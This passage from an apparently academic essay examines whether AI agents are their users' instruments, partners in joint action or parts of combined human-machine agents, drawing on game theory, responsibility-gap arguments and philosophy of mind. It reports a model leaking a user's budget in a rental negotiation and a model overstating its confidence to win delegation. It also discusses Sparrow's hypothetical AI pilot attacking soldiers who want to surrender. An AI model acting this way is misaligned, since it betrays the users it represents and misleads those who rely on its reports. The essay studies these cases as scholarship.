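| 1/2 and 1/2 (the truth) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 ≈ 0.028 | 1/36 ≈ 0.028 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 ≈ 0.031 | 1/64 ≈ 0.016 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 = 0.020 | 1/50 = 0.020 |

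If both firms report their true costs to their programs, each earns 1/36. The first firm can raise its profit to 1/32 by understating its cost as 3/8. Its program then produces more than the firm's true cost justifies, which would lower the firm's profit if the rival's output stayed the same. But the rival's program learns to cut its output from 1/6 to 1/8 in response.

The second firm can reason in the same way. A firm's best report is (2 − x)/4 when the other reports x, so in equilibrium both report 2/5. The firms then produce more than they would with truthful reports, and each one's profit falls to 1/50. A firm that reported truthfully while its rival still reported 2/5 would earn even less, 4/225, or about 0.018. Fershtman and Judd's formula for owners and managers gives the same numbers. Against a rival manager who maximises profit, an owner should choose α = 3/4, which turns a cost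 of 1/2 into 3/8. In equilibrium both owners choose α = 4/5, which turns the cost into 2/5.

### Why the program's utility misleads an observer

Suppose an economist inspects one of these programs in equilibrium, finds that it maximises profit calculated with a cost of 2/5, and takes this to be the program's own preference. The economist would calculate today's output correctly, but the profit based on the program's figures is 1/25, twice what the firm earns.

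Treating the programs' preferences as fixed would also lead to wrong forecasts. Suppose demand grows, so that the price becomes 1.5 − (q₁ + q₂) while true costs stay at 1/2. An economist who makes this assumption will expect each program to produce 11/30 and the price to settle at 23/30, or about 0.77. But the larger market gives the firms more reason to understate their costs, which changes the programs' "preferences". The equilibrium report falls to 3/10, each program produces 2/5, and the price is 0.70.

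The example also complicates the measure of alignment that Sourbut and colleagues use. In equilibrium, each program's utility differs from its user's, yet perfectly aligning one program would cut its user's profit from 0.020 to 0.018. Aligning both would raise each user's profit to 0.028, but neither user can do that alone.

Kolumbus and Nisan calculate what the programs will do by treating them as players who maximise utility, as the two-player view does. For a fixed pair of reports, the calculation needs nothing else. The dispute is over what explains the reports. The two-player model takes the programs' payoffs as given, while the meta-game derives them from what the users want and expect of each other.

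Strategic reports do not always hurt the users. In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's games, one user has an action that is best whatever the other does, and receives a payoff of 2 when both report truthfully. By overstating the value of a different action, that user can change how the other's program behaves. When both users report strategically, their payoffs approach 3 and 4, and both do better than under truthful reports. In two-by-two games of opposed interests, such as variants of matching pennies, each user may gain by misreporting while the other is truthful, but in equilibrium both receive the same payoffs as under truthful reports.

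All this depends on the programs playing repeatedly. If they played only once and neither user could see the other's report, a false report could not change the rival's output, so each user would do best to report truthfully.

### Auctions in which honesty changes sides

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. People who bid for themselves can do no better than to bid what the item is worth to them, because their bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay. In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so people usually bid less than the item is worth to them. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that this can reverse when learning programs do the bidding and people choose only what value to enter into them. People can then gain by entering a false value in a second-price auction, and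 do best to enter the true one in a first-price auction.

In one simulated series of second-price auctions, one user entered a value of 1 and the other entered 0.5. The program bidding for the first user soon won every time, at an average price of about 0.27. The losing program earned nothing whatever it bid, so it did not learn to bid its full 0.5, and its bids stayed scattered below that. A user who values the item at 0.4 and faces a rival who values it at 0.5 always loses if both report truthfully. By reporting 1 instead, the user always wins and gains about 0.13 per auction on average.

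In first-price auctions, a large class of learning programs can settle only on an outcome where the user with the higher value wins and pays roughly the lower value. A second-price auction between truthful people would have the same result, so users have no reason to lie to their programs. An observer who treated the entered value as the program's own preference would therefore judge well who valued the item most in first-price auctions. In the second-price example, the same observer would think the item had gone to the party that valued it most, when the winning user valued it at 0.4 and the losing user at 0.5.

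### Choosing which program to send

Users of language models choose more than a single number. They pick a model, write its instructions and decide which tools it may use. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat these choices as moves in a game played before the programs interact. In their invented example, two parties are about to negotiate a contract. The first chooses between a costly model and a cheap one. The second makes the same choice and also decides whether to add a tool that looks up market prices, which improves its bargaining position. Each cell gives the first party's payoff, then the second's.

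| Second party's choice | First party picks the costly model | First party picks the cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| Costly model, no tool | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Cheap model, no tool | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Costly model with tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Cheap model with tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Whatever the other party does, the first does better with the cheap model and the second does best with the cheap model and the tool, so they end up with 3.90 each, a total of 7.80. Both would have been better off with costly models and no tool, for a total of 8.14. If the platform hosting the negotiation banned the tool, both would choose cheap models and the total would be 8.47, although the second party would get slightly less than before the ban.

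Madmon and Tennenholtz repeat the exercise with recorded results from bargaining between 13 older language models. If users chose freely, those on one side would choose Claude 3.5 Sonnet and those on the other Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A platform that allowed only Google's Gemini models, except one outdated version, would raise the users' combined payoff by about 11%. Recommending particular pairs of models and giving vouchers to users who follow the recommendation would raise it by about 30%, before subtracting the cost of the vouchers.

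The method does not require knowing what the models want, because their bargaining habits affect the game only through the users' payoffs. It can therefore be applied widely, but its success cannot show that the models lack preferences. A user could choose between two human lawyers with the same kind of table of past results, and lawyers do have preferences. The method also relies on recorded results, which would mislead users if the models behaved differently against new opponents or for higher stakes.

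### Agents that people use

In moral philosophy, the instrument view is compatible with a program being an agent. Functionalists define mental states by the roles they play in producing behaviour. On their account, a system is an agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and the capacity to act when the two differ. A program that plays Go easily meets these conditions because it keeps track of the board, aims at a winning position and selects moves that lead there. But it is only a "minimal" agent, which can act but lacks whatever moral responsibility requires.

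Many animals are minimal agents too, and people use them as instruments. Riders use horses to reach a destination, and police officers use dogs to find drugs or subdue suspects. If a police dog bites a bystander, people can still be responsible for the harm, even though the dog is an agent. Their responsibility depends on whether the trainer prepared the dog properly and warned the police about its temper, and whether the handler kept control of it and took it only where the risk was acceptable. Similarly, a passenger uses a self-driving car to get home while the car heads for an address. Neither has to intend that they make the journey together, as a joint action would require. The car's makers must train and test it, and its user must not take reckless risks with it. Both have stricter duties than people who work with dogs, because they have more control over the car than those people have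 over a dog.

One objection is that nobody can foresee what a learning system will do. The reply distinguishes two cases. In the first, people know that they cannot predict the system's behaviour. This is harmless with a chess program, but anyone who knowingly sends out an unpredictable armed robot is reckless, and the unpredictability adds to their blame. In the second, the system is reliable but carries a small remaining risk, as a well-trained guard dog does. If the risk was low and everyone took proper care, any harm is an accident, and people do not normally assume that someone is to blame for every accident.

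The comparison with animals supports a claim about responsibility but leaves the question of preferences open. A police dog has appetites and fears that no handler chose, and a handler who ignored them would predict its behaviour badly. By the same reasoning, a program could be its user's instrument when people assign blame and a separate player when they predict prices. The game theorists' version, unlike the philosophers', requires that the user's choices determine what the program pursues.

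### Whose instrument?

That condition is doubtful when several parties shape the program. Unlike a breeder who has sold a dog, a carmaker can keep changing a car's software after the sale to suit its own judgement of how the car should drive. In online advertising, the company that runs the auction often supplies the program that bids in it. Kolumbus and Nisan wonder whether such software serves the advertiser. If it did not, they would expect another company to offer a program that did, but this would help only advertisers who noticed the difference and were free to switch.

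The difficulty grows when one company's software advises people on both sides. Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Really Playing?*, model AI providers that each instruct a large population of clients and try to maximise those clients' total payoff. The clients meet at random and follow their provider's instructions. If each provider advises people in only one role, such as sellers, the possible outcomes are exactly the equilibria of the original game between clients, so a model with only the clients as players gives the same results.

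The result changes when a provider advises both roles. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, both people lose 2 if they cooperate and 4 if they defect, while a lone defector loses nothing and the victim loses 5. Independent players all defect and lose 4. If one provider advises 90% of the people in each role and another advises the other 10%, there is only one equilibrium, in which the large provider tells all its clients to cooperate and the small one tells all its clients to defect. The large provider's clients lose 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3 on average. The small provider's clients lose 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 on average, because they mostly meet people who cooperate.

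A model with the clients as players would have predicted that they all defect. It fails because the large provider's instructions do not serve each client's individual interest. Any one client could ignore the advice, defect, and lose 0.4 on average instead of 2.3. Shaki and colleagues conclude that people should not regard providers such as language models only as tools. They present this scenario as a possible future, not a description of current products, and it depends on clients obeying even when they would do better by disobeying. They cite evidence that people often follow AI advice against their own judgement, though people might be less willing to do so when it means a loss this large.

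A defender of the instrument view can accept the whole analysis and reply that the program is still an instrument, but more the provider's than the client's. The players would then be companies, which have owners, revenues and plans, and the mathematics does not require the software to have preferences. This reply concedes that the user is not the only player on their side, but still explains what the program does by somebody's choices rather than by its own preferences. For an advertiser whose bidding software also bids for competitors, whose choices those are may matter more than whether the software is an agent.

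### When the program departs from its instructions

Programs sometimes act against their users without anyone planning it. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes a rental negotiation in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 told the other side its user's budget and lease constraints. In financial-advice scenarios, the model changed its recommendations in response to made-up endorsements and false urgency, although it had information about the users' need for ready cash. No sensible user would choose a strategy that reveals their budget. The paper's explanation is that training a model to be helpful, harmless and honest does not teach it what to keep from the other party. For example, an honest answer that helps a landlord can cost the tenant money.

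On this explanation, the leak is a side effect of the developer's choices, and the instrument view can treat it as a design flaw in a tool. Choosing that model was still the user's move, and the leak is one of its consequences. But unlike the firms, which set what their programs maximised when they entered a cost of 2/5, users choose among ready-made programs and may discover only afterwards what they maximise.

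*The Confidence Game* (2026) instead models the program as a player that decides how confident to appear, so that its user will delegate to it. In an experiment, the researchers told a language model its true chance of being right on each task and let it choose what to signal. In situations where the only equilibrium was for the program always to exaggerate low confidence, the language model did so about 72% of the time. This is some evidence that modelling the program as strategic can predict how it behaves towards its user, which a model with the user as the only player leaves out. But the game offered the program a fee for winning the user's trust, so the experiment shows that a language model can pursue a payoff researchers give it, without showing that it has preferences of its own.

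The defender can answer each such case by pointing to a choice somebody made in the user's instructions, the developer's training or the design of the researchers' game. But if that answer is always available, no behaviour could count against the view, and "the program is an instrument" becomes as empty as "agents maximise their utility" when utility means whatever they do. To avoid this, the defender has to say in advance whose choice controls the behaviour and how the behaviour will change if that choice does. If the budget leak comes from training that neglects the user's interests, then training the model to protect confidential information, as *Loyal Agents* proposes, should also stop the leak in new kinds of negotiation. If the model still favoured the landlord in other ways, that prediction would be wrong.

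## Person and machine as partners in a joint action

Some things people do together don't divide into a separate action for each person. In a duet, each musician plays a part, but neither performs the duet alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* lists walking together, painting a house and executing a pass play in football as examples. Hardly anyone doubts that such activities exist, but philosophers disagree about what distinguishes them from individual actions that happen side by side.

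On the joint-action view, a person and a machine can act together, and the machine is an agent that contributes to what they do. A list of what each did alone would leave out what they did together, such as driving home. Philosophers have defended the view mainly as an answer to the problem that, when a machine chooses how to act and someone dies, it can seem that nobody is responsible.

### The responsibility gap

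Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines a military aircraft with an advanced AI pilot that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The machine has reasons for the attack, such as frightening other enemy soldiers or avoiding the burden of guarding prisoners, and has not malfunctioned. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom to charge when the pilot is an AI.

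If the programmers warned the military that the system could attack the wrong targets, the military took on that risk. More importantly, a system that learns from experience will do things that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer also accepts a risk, as officers do when they order artillery fire that may land off target. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence its actions without determining them, and Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to punish the officer. He argues that the machine itself cannot be punished unless it can suffer, in a way that would make people feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent.

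The result is a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems wrong to hold anyone responsible. Sparrow finds a similar problem with child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that their commanders don't control them, but don't understand enough to deserve punishment. Because he thinks a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death, he concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons.

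Much of Sparrow's argument depends on his definition of autonomy, under which nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does. This makes a responsibility gap almost automatic for any machine that is autonomous but cannot suffer. Liability for negligent hiring suggests that someone else can be responsible, although a defender of Sparrow could answer that a careless employer is to blame for the hiring and not for what the employee did. But the officer could likewise be to blame for sending out the machine, which would at least narrow the gap.

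In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher separates the problem of compensating people harmed by machines from the problem of punishing a wrongdoer. He is concerned with everyday machines that have a high degree of "autonomous power", which increases with the number of things a machine can do, and the range of surroundings in which it can do them, without human control. A landmine has very little because it can only explode, a self-driving car has much more, and a drone that a human steers remotely has none. Danaher thinks the law can deal with compensation, for example by making manufacturers pay without proof of fault or by paying victims from an insurance fund.

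Punishment is harder because the person punished should deserve it. By the usual standard, they must have intended the harm or been reckless or grossly negligent. A manufacturer whose car learned to do something unforeseeable may have done none of these, and the car cannot deserve punishment either. Yet people readily see an agent behind events, punish rule-breakers even when it leaves them worse off, and match the punishment to what they think the offender deserves. Danaher therefore expects a retribution gap, in which machines cause more harm and people look for someone to punish but find no one who deserves it.

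He doesn't conclude that people should stop using the machines. His prediction depends on whether the desire to punish human offenders extends to harm caused by machines, and anecdotal evidence suggests that it does. After a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation.

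### A ladder of agency

Both arguments assume that some machines act independently of the people around them. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) agrees that self-driving cars and military robots are agents but denies that they act independently. He distinguishes kinds of agency by what an agent can do within a particular domain, such as traffic.

| Kind of agency | What it requires | Automated car | Small child | Adult |
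|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Pursuing a goal in response to the surroundings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Principled | Also keeping to rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised and deferential | Also acting under an authority who can intervene | Yes | Yes | Yes, but can also act without supervision |
| Responsible | Keeping to rules, understanding criticism, and defending or changing one's conduct in reply | No | No | Yes |
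| Independent | Acting on one's own | No | Yes | Yes |

A robot that searches a room for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket has basic agency. A footballer who tries to score within the rules has principled agency, which is also supervised when there is a referee. A self-driving car can navigate, obey traffic law and give up control to a human, but it cannot discuss the reasons for its actions.

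For Nyholm, whether an action is joint also depends on who set the goal. A small child who plays with toys while a parent watches is acting alone. If the parent tells the child to rake leaves and checks that the child does it properly, the two are acting together, even if the child does most of the work. An automated car is like the child raking leaves, because the passenger decides to go to the grocery store, designers and lawmakers decide how safely the car must drive, and people can stop it or change its software.

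He then imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would give orders if necessary. They rob the bank together, but the adult is responsible, having started and managed the robbery and being the only fully responsible moral agent of the two. Similarly, a person can be responsible for what a car does even when the car does nearly all the driving.

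Nyholm uses the idea of person and machine as partners to interpret two crashes from 2016. In February, one of Google's self-driving test cars hit a bus in Mountain View, California. Nobody was hurt, and Google accepted some responsibility. In May, a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck that its sensors had missed, killing the man in the Tesla. Tesla stated that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm argues that both responses can make sense. If the person in the car supervises the driving and would take over when necessary, that person is the responsible partner. If the maker monitors the car and keeps updating it to fit the maker's own view of how it should drive, responsibility lies mainly with the people who build and update it.

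The two crashes are harder to tell apart than this suggests. Tesla also promised to update its equipment so that the sensors would better detect moving objects in strong sunlight, so by Nyholm's own test the company was supervising the car too.

Nyholm accepts that there could be a real gap if people lost control of a machine and could not stop it, or if a robot appeared out of thin air and joined a battle. But he objects to using such cases to judge machines that people can stop and update. Like defenders of the instrument view, he denies that unpredictability alone excuses anyone.

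### What acting together requires

Whether a supervised machine is a partner depends on what joint action requires. The philosopher Michael Bratman developed an influential account of "shared cooperative activity". In the summary given by *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (Hoffman, 2003), the parties respond to each other, are committed to the activity, and are committed to supporting each other. It is harder to say which states of mind produce such behaviour. *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman, 2022) gives five conditions, using the example of two people who travel to Boston together. These conditions can be applied to the seller of the used Camry and the AI agent that bargains for her.

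Each traveller must intend that the two of them travel to Boston, not just that he or she gets there. So the seller and the program must each intend that they sell the car together. A functionalist can grant the program an aim, because some state in it steers its offers towards a sale, but an intention that *they* sell the car would also have to cover the seller's part. The program's words are weak evidence of such an intention, since a language model can write "let's sell your car" whatever is steering its offers. Its behaviour when plans change is better evidence. If the seller finds a good buyer herself, a program that aims only to close its own deal will go on bargaining, while one that aims at their selling the car will stop and help with the paperwork. But a program that helps might aim only for the car to be sold, no matter who sells it.

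The travellers' intentions must also interlock, meaning that each intends the trip to happen partly through the other's intention to go. A traveller who plans to throw the other into the trunk of the car does not meet this condition. Neither would a program that got the seller's approval by hiding the buyer's terms from her. A program that told her the terms and waited for her answer might meet it.

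Bratman also requires that the parties' more detailed plans mesh, so that both plans can succeed, and that each party respond to the other. If the seller needs the car until Friday and the program promises it to the buyer for Wednesday, their plans don't mesh. A program that can read her calendar could avoid this, but to meet the second requirement she would also have to adjust to what the program does. Under full delegation, as in Anthropic's market, she cannot do so during the bargaining. A programmer and a coding assistant who revise each other's work come much closer to meeting this condition.

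The next condition is that each party's intention lasts only as long as the other's. This is fairly easy to meet if both parties already have the right intentions. A well-behaved program stops when the seller withdraws her instruction, and she can't keep intending to sell the car with a program that no longer works.

Finally, the parties must be able to know most of this about each other from evidence, but users often have a reason to prevent that. A seller who enters a false limit of $20,000 to make her program bargain harder hides her real plan from her supposed partner. The firms in Kolumbus and Nisan's model do the same when they understate their costs. These false reports, which best illustrate the instrument view, are therefore poor examples of joint action.

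### Supervision without a shared intention

Critics of Nyholm argue that supervision doesn't guarantee even the first of these conditions. A passenger who watches the road, ready to take over, can just be using the car to get home, as on the instrument view, without either party intending that they make the journey together.

One reply is that the travellers in Bratman's example are equals, whereas a passenger has authority over a car. Philosophers have extended his conditions to cases like this, where the subordinate adopts the authority's orders as part of its own plan and changes the rest of the plan to fit, and both know this. But the parties must still share an intention to act together, which the passenger and the car may lack.

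The critics also explain the bank robbery by saying that the adult uses the child as an instrument. The adult is responsible on this explanation too, so blaming the adult is no evidence that the two acted together. The same is true of the crashes, where treating the car as an instrument would also lead us to look for the people who controlled it.

Other theories of joint action exclude current machines more firmly. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert holds that people who act together take on obligations to each other, and a car can't have obligations. John Searle treats shared intentions as a basic feature of biological minds. Bratman's theory is more open to machines because he thinks joint action often brings obligations but doesn't depend on them. He imagines a string quartet whose members insist that they owe each other nothing. They can still play together if each intends that they do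 and adjusts to the others.

Bratman's theory also gives Nyholm's defenders a partial answer to the critics. Bratman claims only that his conditions are sufficient for acting together, and he allows that other psychological mechanisms might also make it possible. A car that fails the conditions could therefore still be a partner in some other way, but a defender would have to say how. If it is enough for one party to set the goal and supervise, then a rider and a horse also act together, and so do a police officer and a sniffer dog. Some people may accept this. But the lower the standard, the less "acting together" adds to the claim that a person is using something with limited agency of its own.

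Engineers could also build machines to meet the higher standard. Robotics researchers have demonstrated a humanoid robot that handles objects with a person, takes turns, and communicates so that the two keep the same beliefs about the task. They designed it to support its partner and to show commitment to the joint task as well as to its own part. A behaviourist about mental states would say that a robot that reliably does these things has the relevant intentions, while a mentalist would want to know whether a lasting inner state explains the behaviour.

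### Two partners who are not on the same team

Another objection is that even if the car is a partner, it is unclear whose partner it is. Nyholm himself describes a car whose owner chooses the destination while the company that built it decides how it drives. The car works with both, but the owner and the company share no project and may want different things.

Nyholm suggests finding the most responsible person by asking who supervises the car, who can stop it, whose driving preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it, and who understands broadly how it works. He adds that ownership and people's roles matter too. The objection is that the answer to each question may be a different person. The owner can stop the car, one team of engineers can update it, and another company may have written part of the software. If the car crashes because it was in the wrong place at the wrong time,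 the questions don't settle whether to blame the person who chose the destination or the people who wrote the navigation software.

Nyholm calls these questions very difficult and doesn't try to settle them. He thinks they concern which people bear the most responsibility, and that some people clearly bear a good deal of it. His critics reply that a gap may remain even when everyone involved is known, because dividing the blame among many people can leave each with too small a share, and the shares may not add up to match the harm.

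This reply is strongest against the idea that collaboration closes the retribution gap. If ten people each took reasonable care, their contributions do not add up to one grossly negligent person. One could call the crash an accident and say nobody deserves punishment, but the victim's family may still want someone punished, which is the mismatch Danaher describes. Calling the driving a joint action helps identify the people involved, but it doesn't make any of them more culpable. Some proposals for the law of negligence nevertheless start from Bratman's conditions.

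### "What should we do?"

Bratman analyses joint action in terms of individuals' intentions, while some game theorists start from the group. According to the philosopher Natalie Gold, Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach separately developed the theory of team reasoning to account for games in which many people make a choice that seems rational but that standard game theory can't explain or predict.

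*What Is Team Reasoning?* quotes one of Bacharach's examples, a game called Hi-Lo. Two people each click on A or B without communicating. If both click on A, each receives £100. If both click on B, each receives £1, and if they choose differently they get nothing. A seems the obvious choice, but the usual reasoning of game theory does not lead to it.

| | Second player chooses high | Second player chooses low |
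|---|---|---|
| First player chooses high | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| First player chooses low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player should choose whatever they expect the other to choose. So the first player needs to predict what the second will do, but that depends on what the second expects the first to do, and so on without end. Both choosing high is a Nash equilibrium, but so is both choosing low, since a player who switched alone would get 0 instead of 1. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses high with a probability of 1/3 and gets 2/3 on average. The players can't use best-reply reasoning to decide among the three.

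If each player treats the other's choices as equally likely, both choose high, but for a reason that depends on a false belief about the other. High is then worth 1/2 × 2 = 1 and low is worth 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, but this calculation assumes that the other player chooses at random, when each is supposed to be facing someone as rational as themselves. Their shared preference for the high outcome gives each a reason to hope that the other chooses high, but no reason to expect it.

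Players who team reason ask "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?" The four combinations of choices are worth 2, 1, 0 and 0 to each player, and the best is for both to choose high. Each player therefore chooses high. *What Is Team Reasoning?* quotes Bacharach's definition, in which a person who team reasons finds the best feasible combination of actions for all the team's members and then does their own part in it. *Theories of Team Agency* (2007) treats this as an explicit pattern of inference from premises about the situation and the agents' goals to a conclusion about how to act.

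Team reasoning is different from caring more about the other player. If each Hi-Lo player added the other's payoff to their own, the payoffs would become 4, 2 and 0, and the problem would be the same. Any attempt to make a person and a program cooperate just by giving them the same preferences faces this problem. In Sourbut and colleagues' terms, two players who both choose low are perfectly aligned and perfectly capable as individuals, yet they get half of what they could have. Two team reasoners do what a single planner would tell them to do, without needing instructions.

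Team reasoning can also change the prediction when interests conflict. In the Prisoner's Dilemma where two faithful programs left their users with 0.05 each instead of 0.95, a team that wants the highest total prefers mutual cooperation, which yields 1.90, to one person defecting (1.00) or both defecting (0.10). Two team reasoners therefore cooperate, but a team reasoner who meets someone reasoning as an individual gets nothing. For this reason, Sugden makes assurance part of the theory, so that people have a reason to do their part when they have good grounds to believe that the others will do theirs.

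### When a player thinks as "we"

In standard game theory, the modeller decides who the players are before the analysis begins. Bacharach instead allowed the framing of the agent to vary between people and occasions. A frame, in his sense, is the set of concepts someone uses to think about a decision. Someone who doesn't think of the other player as part of a "we" can only ask what to do as an individual. Features of the situation, such as an obvious common interest, make the team frame more likely to come to mind, but people don't adopt it by first working out that it would be beneficial.

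If the frame can vary, a team reasoner must allow for the chance that the other player doesn't share it. Suppose that in Hi-Lo anyone who doesn't think as a team member chooses low out of habit, and that each player thinks as a team member with probability w. If team reasoners choose high, each player receives on average

2w² + (1 − w)²,

because the two fail to match whenever only one of them is a team reasoner. If team reasoners choose low, everyone receives 1. High is the better plan only when w is greater than 2/3. At w = 0.8 it gives 1.32, and at w = 0.6 it gives 0.88.

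On this approach, whether two parties count as one agent or two depends partly on how they see their situation. The same two people might act as a team in one game and as opponents in the next, even though neither they nor the payoffs have changed. An observer who decided in advance whether to model them as one agent or two would predict one of those games badly.

### Team reasoning with machines

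Researchers have proposed team reasoning as a way for robots to plan with people. In one example, a person and a robot are building a tower from bricks, and each would prefer the other to do the work. Each is better off waiting whatever the other does, so the tower never gets built. If they adopt a common ranking of outcomes, in which it is best for the person to take the next brick because the person is closer to it, there are still two equilibria. Either the person takes the brick while the robot waits, or the robot takes it while the person waits. As in Hi-Lo, best-reply reasoning doesn't determine which one to play. If both ask what the pair should do, the person takes the brick and the robot waits.

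Since engineers can't program the person, the robot would have to predict which plan the pair would choose, check whether the person's movements fit that plan, and, if not, revise its estimate of what both partners want. The method requires the partners to share a goal and a way of ranking plans, and to be able to observe each other. When plans are equally good, the partners need some further signal to choose between them, such as one of them starting to move. The method's designers outlined it and left testing for later. They expect people to find such a robot predictable because some experiments suggest that people use team reasoning themselves.

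Tests between machines are more advanced. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies of the same language model in one-shot games. The copies could not communicate, but each was told that it was playing against another copy. In most types of two-player game, the commercially hosted models and several models with downloadable weights scored above the Nash baseline and came close to the best joint outcome. The downloadable models scored below the baseline in games where the players had to choose different actions, and in games with two good outcomes that each favoured a different player. Coordination was also much less reliable in larger teams. With three actions to choose from, most models scored below the baseline.

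These results are compatible with team reasoning, but a model playing against its copy could also succeed at matching games by assuming that the copy will make the same choice. That assumption fails when the players need to choose differently. Team reasoning may not help there either, since two combinations can be equally good for the team, so we can't tell from the models' failures which kind of reasoning they used. A person bargaining or building alongside a program isn't a copy of it, so they can't rely on the same assumption and need some other reason to expect the program to reason about what the two of them should do.

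## The combined human-machine system as the agent

Team reasoners are still two individuals, each of whom may or may not think as "we", and Nyholm's partners are still two agents, one supervising the other. A more radical view treats the person and the machine together as the agent, and holds that each is what it is only as part of that combination. If so, separate payoff columns for the Camry's seller and her program describe two parties that existed before the sale, although the sale is made by the two combined.

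Versions of this view come from sociology, research on work teams and the philosophy of mind. They differ on whether the combined system has preferences of its own.

### A person with a gun

Actor-network theory attributes actions to networks of people and things. The sociologist Bruno Latour, one of its founders, explains the idea in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* through the American dispute over guns. In his deliberately exaggerated version, one side thinks the gun turns a good citizen into a criminal, while the other thinks it is a neutral tool for doing what its owner already wanted to do.

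Latour imagines an angry person who wants to injure someone but isn't strong enough, and so picks up a gun. The person may keep the original goal and use the gun only as a tool. Or the gun's function may take over, so that the person merely serves it. Latour thinks a third result is more common, in which the combination has a goal that neither part had before. The person who only wanted to injure now wants to kill. The gun has also changed, because a gun aimed at someone is no longer the gun that lay in a drawer. Latour concludes that the actor is "someone else", a citizen-gun.

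Latour extends the argument from goals to actions. In his example, a chimpanzee that can't reach a banana sharpens a stick and uses it. He writes that the chimp plus the stick "reach" the banana, with a plural verb because neither reaches it alone. Similarly, he says that the US Air Force flies, not its bombers, because flying also takes pilots, launch pads and much else.

If Latour is right, the preferences people had before using a machine are a poor guide to what they will do with it. A FutureLearn course describes another of his examples, the speed bump. Drivers who used to slow down to avoid endangering people now slow down to protect their car's suspension. Either reason would make them slow down on a busy afternoon, but only the second still applies on an empty street at night.

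A game theorist can explain both examples without a new agent. The gun gives the person an extra option, and the bump makes driving fast less attractive. A seller who hates haggling might take $19,000 for her Camry when she bargains for herself, but insist on $21,000 when a program haggles for her. Her preferences over money and effort could be the same in both cases. Latour's account predicts something different only if using the program changes what she wants. One sign of such a change would be that she later turns down $19,000 when bargaining for herself, even though she finds haggling as unpleasant as before and nothing else has changed.

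### A ship's navigation team

In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins treats a ship's navigation team and its instruments as the system that thinks. Several people work out the ship's position together, using instruments and established ways of passing information to one another. Hutchins argues that studying any one person's mind will therefore not explain how the team finds the position, and that the unit to study is the team with its equipment. Researchers call this approach distributed cognition.

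The argument is about who does the thinking, and it doesn't establish whose preferences the thinking serves. A sailor who would rather be ashore can still take an accurate reading, and the team will find the same position whether the captain wants to enter the port or avoid it. Likewise, a seller who knows her car and a program with market data might work out a price that neither could have found alone. They would then be a single system for estimating prices, but the seller might still want the most money while the program was built to close deals quickly.

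### Otto's notebook

A third argument still treats the individual as the agent but counts some outside resources as part of that individual. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* distinguishes distributed cognition, which studies how people and artefacts coordinate their work, from the theory of the extended mind, which concerns when an outside resource becomes part of one person's cognitive system.

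*The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Clark and Chalmers, begins with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while turning it in one's head takes about 1,000. Players turn shapes on the screen partly to find out whether they will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that people would call this thinking if an implant in the brain did the same job, and that doing it outside the skull shouldn't make a difference.

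Clark and Chalmers then apply this reasoning to beliefs. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. She believed it was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address, because the information was available in her memory. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address and goes to 53rd Street. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so they conclude that Otto, too, believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked. If a twin with an identical brain had written "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake, the twin would believe the museum was on 51st Street.

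An external resource counts as part of a person's mind only if it meets certain conditions, as Otto's notebook does. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, can easily get at the information, and trusts it automatically. He also wrote each entry because he had consciously accepted it, although Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether this last condition is necessary.

Clark and Chalmers suggest that desires might also extend beyond the person, as when a waiter remembers a regular customer's favourite meals. By that reasoning, the minimum prices that a seller has stored in her program could be part of her preferences, and someone who altered them would be interfering with her as well as with her software. But the preferences would still be hers, just as Otto is still the same person when he uses his notebook, whereas Latour's combination is a new actor with new goals.

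Gertler argues in *The Narrow Mind* that the theory has consequences few people would accept. Suppose Otto's twin Ingo also has Alzheimer's, and the two share one notebook. They would then share the very same beliefs, so their minds would overlap. This problem could arise in practice when one model represents both sides of a sale, as Claude did in Anthropic's market. If the buyer and seller both relied on the model as Otto relies on his notebook, their minds would overlap while they bargained against each other.

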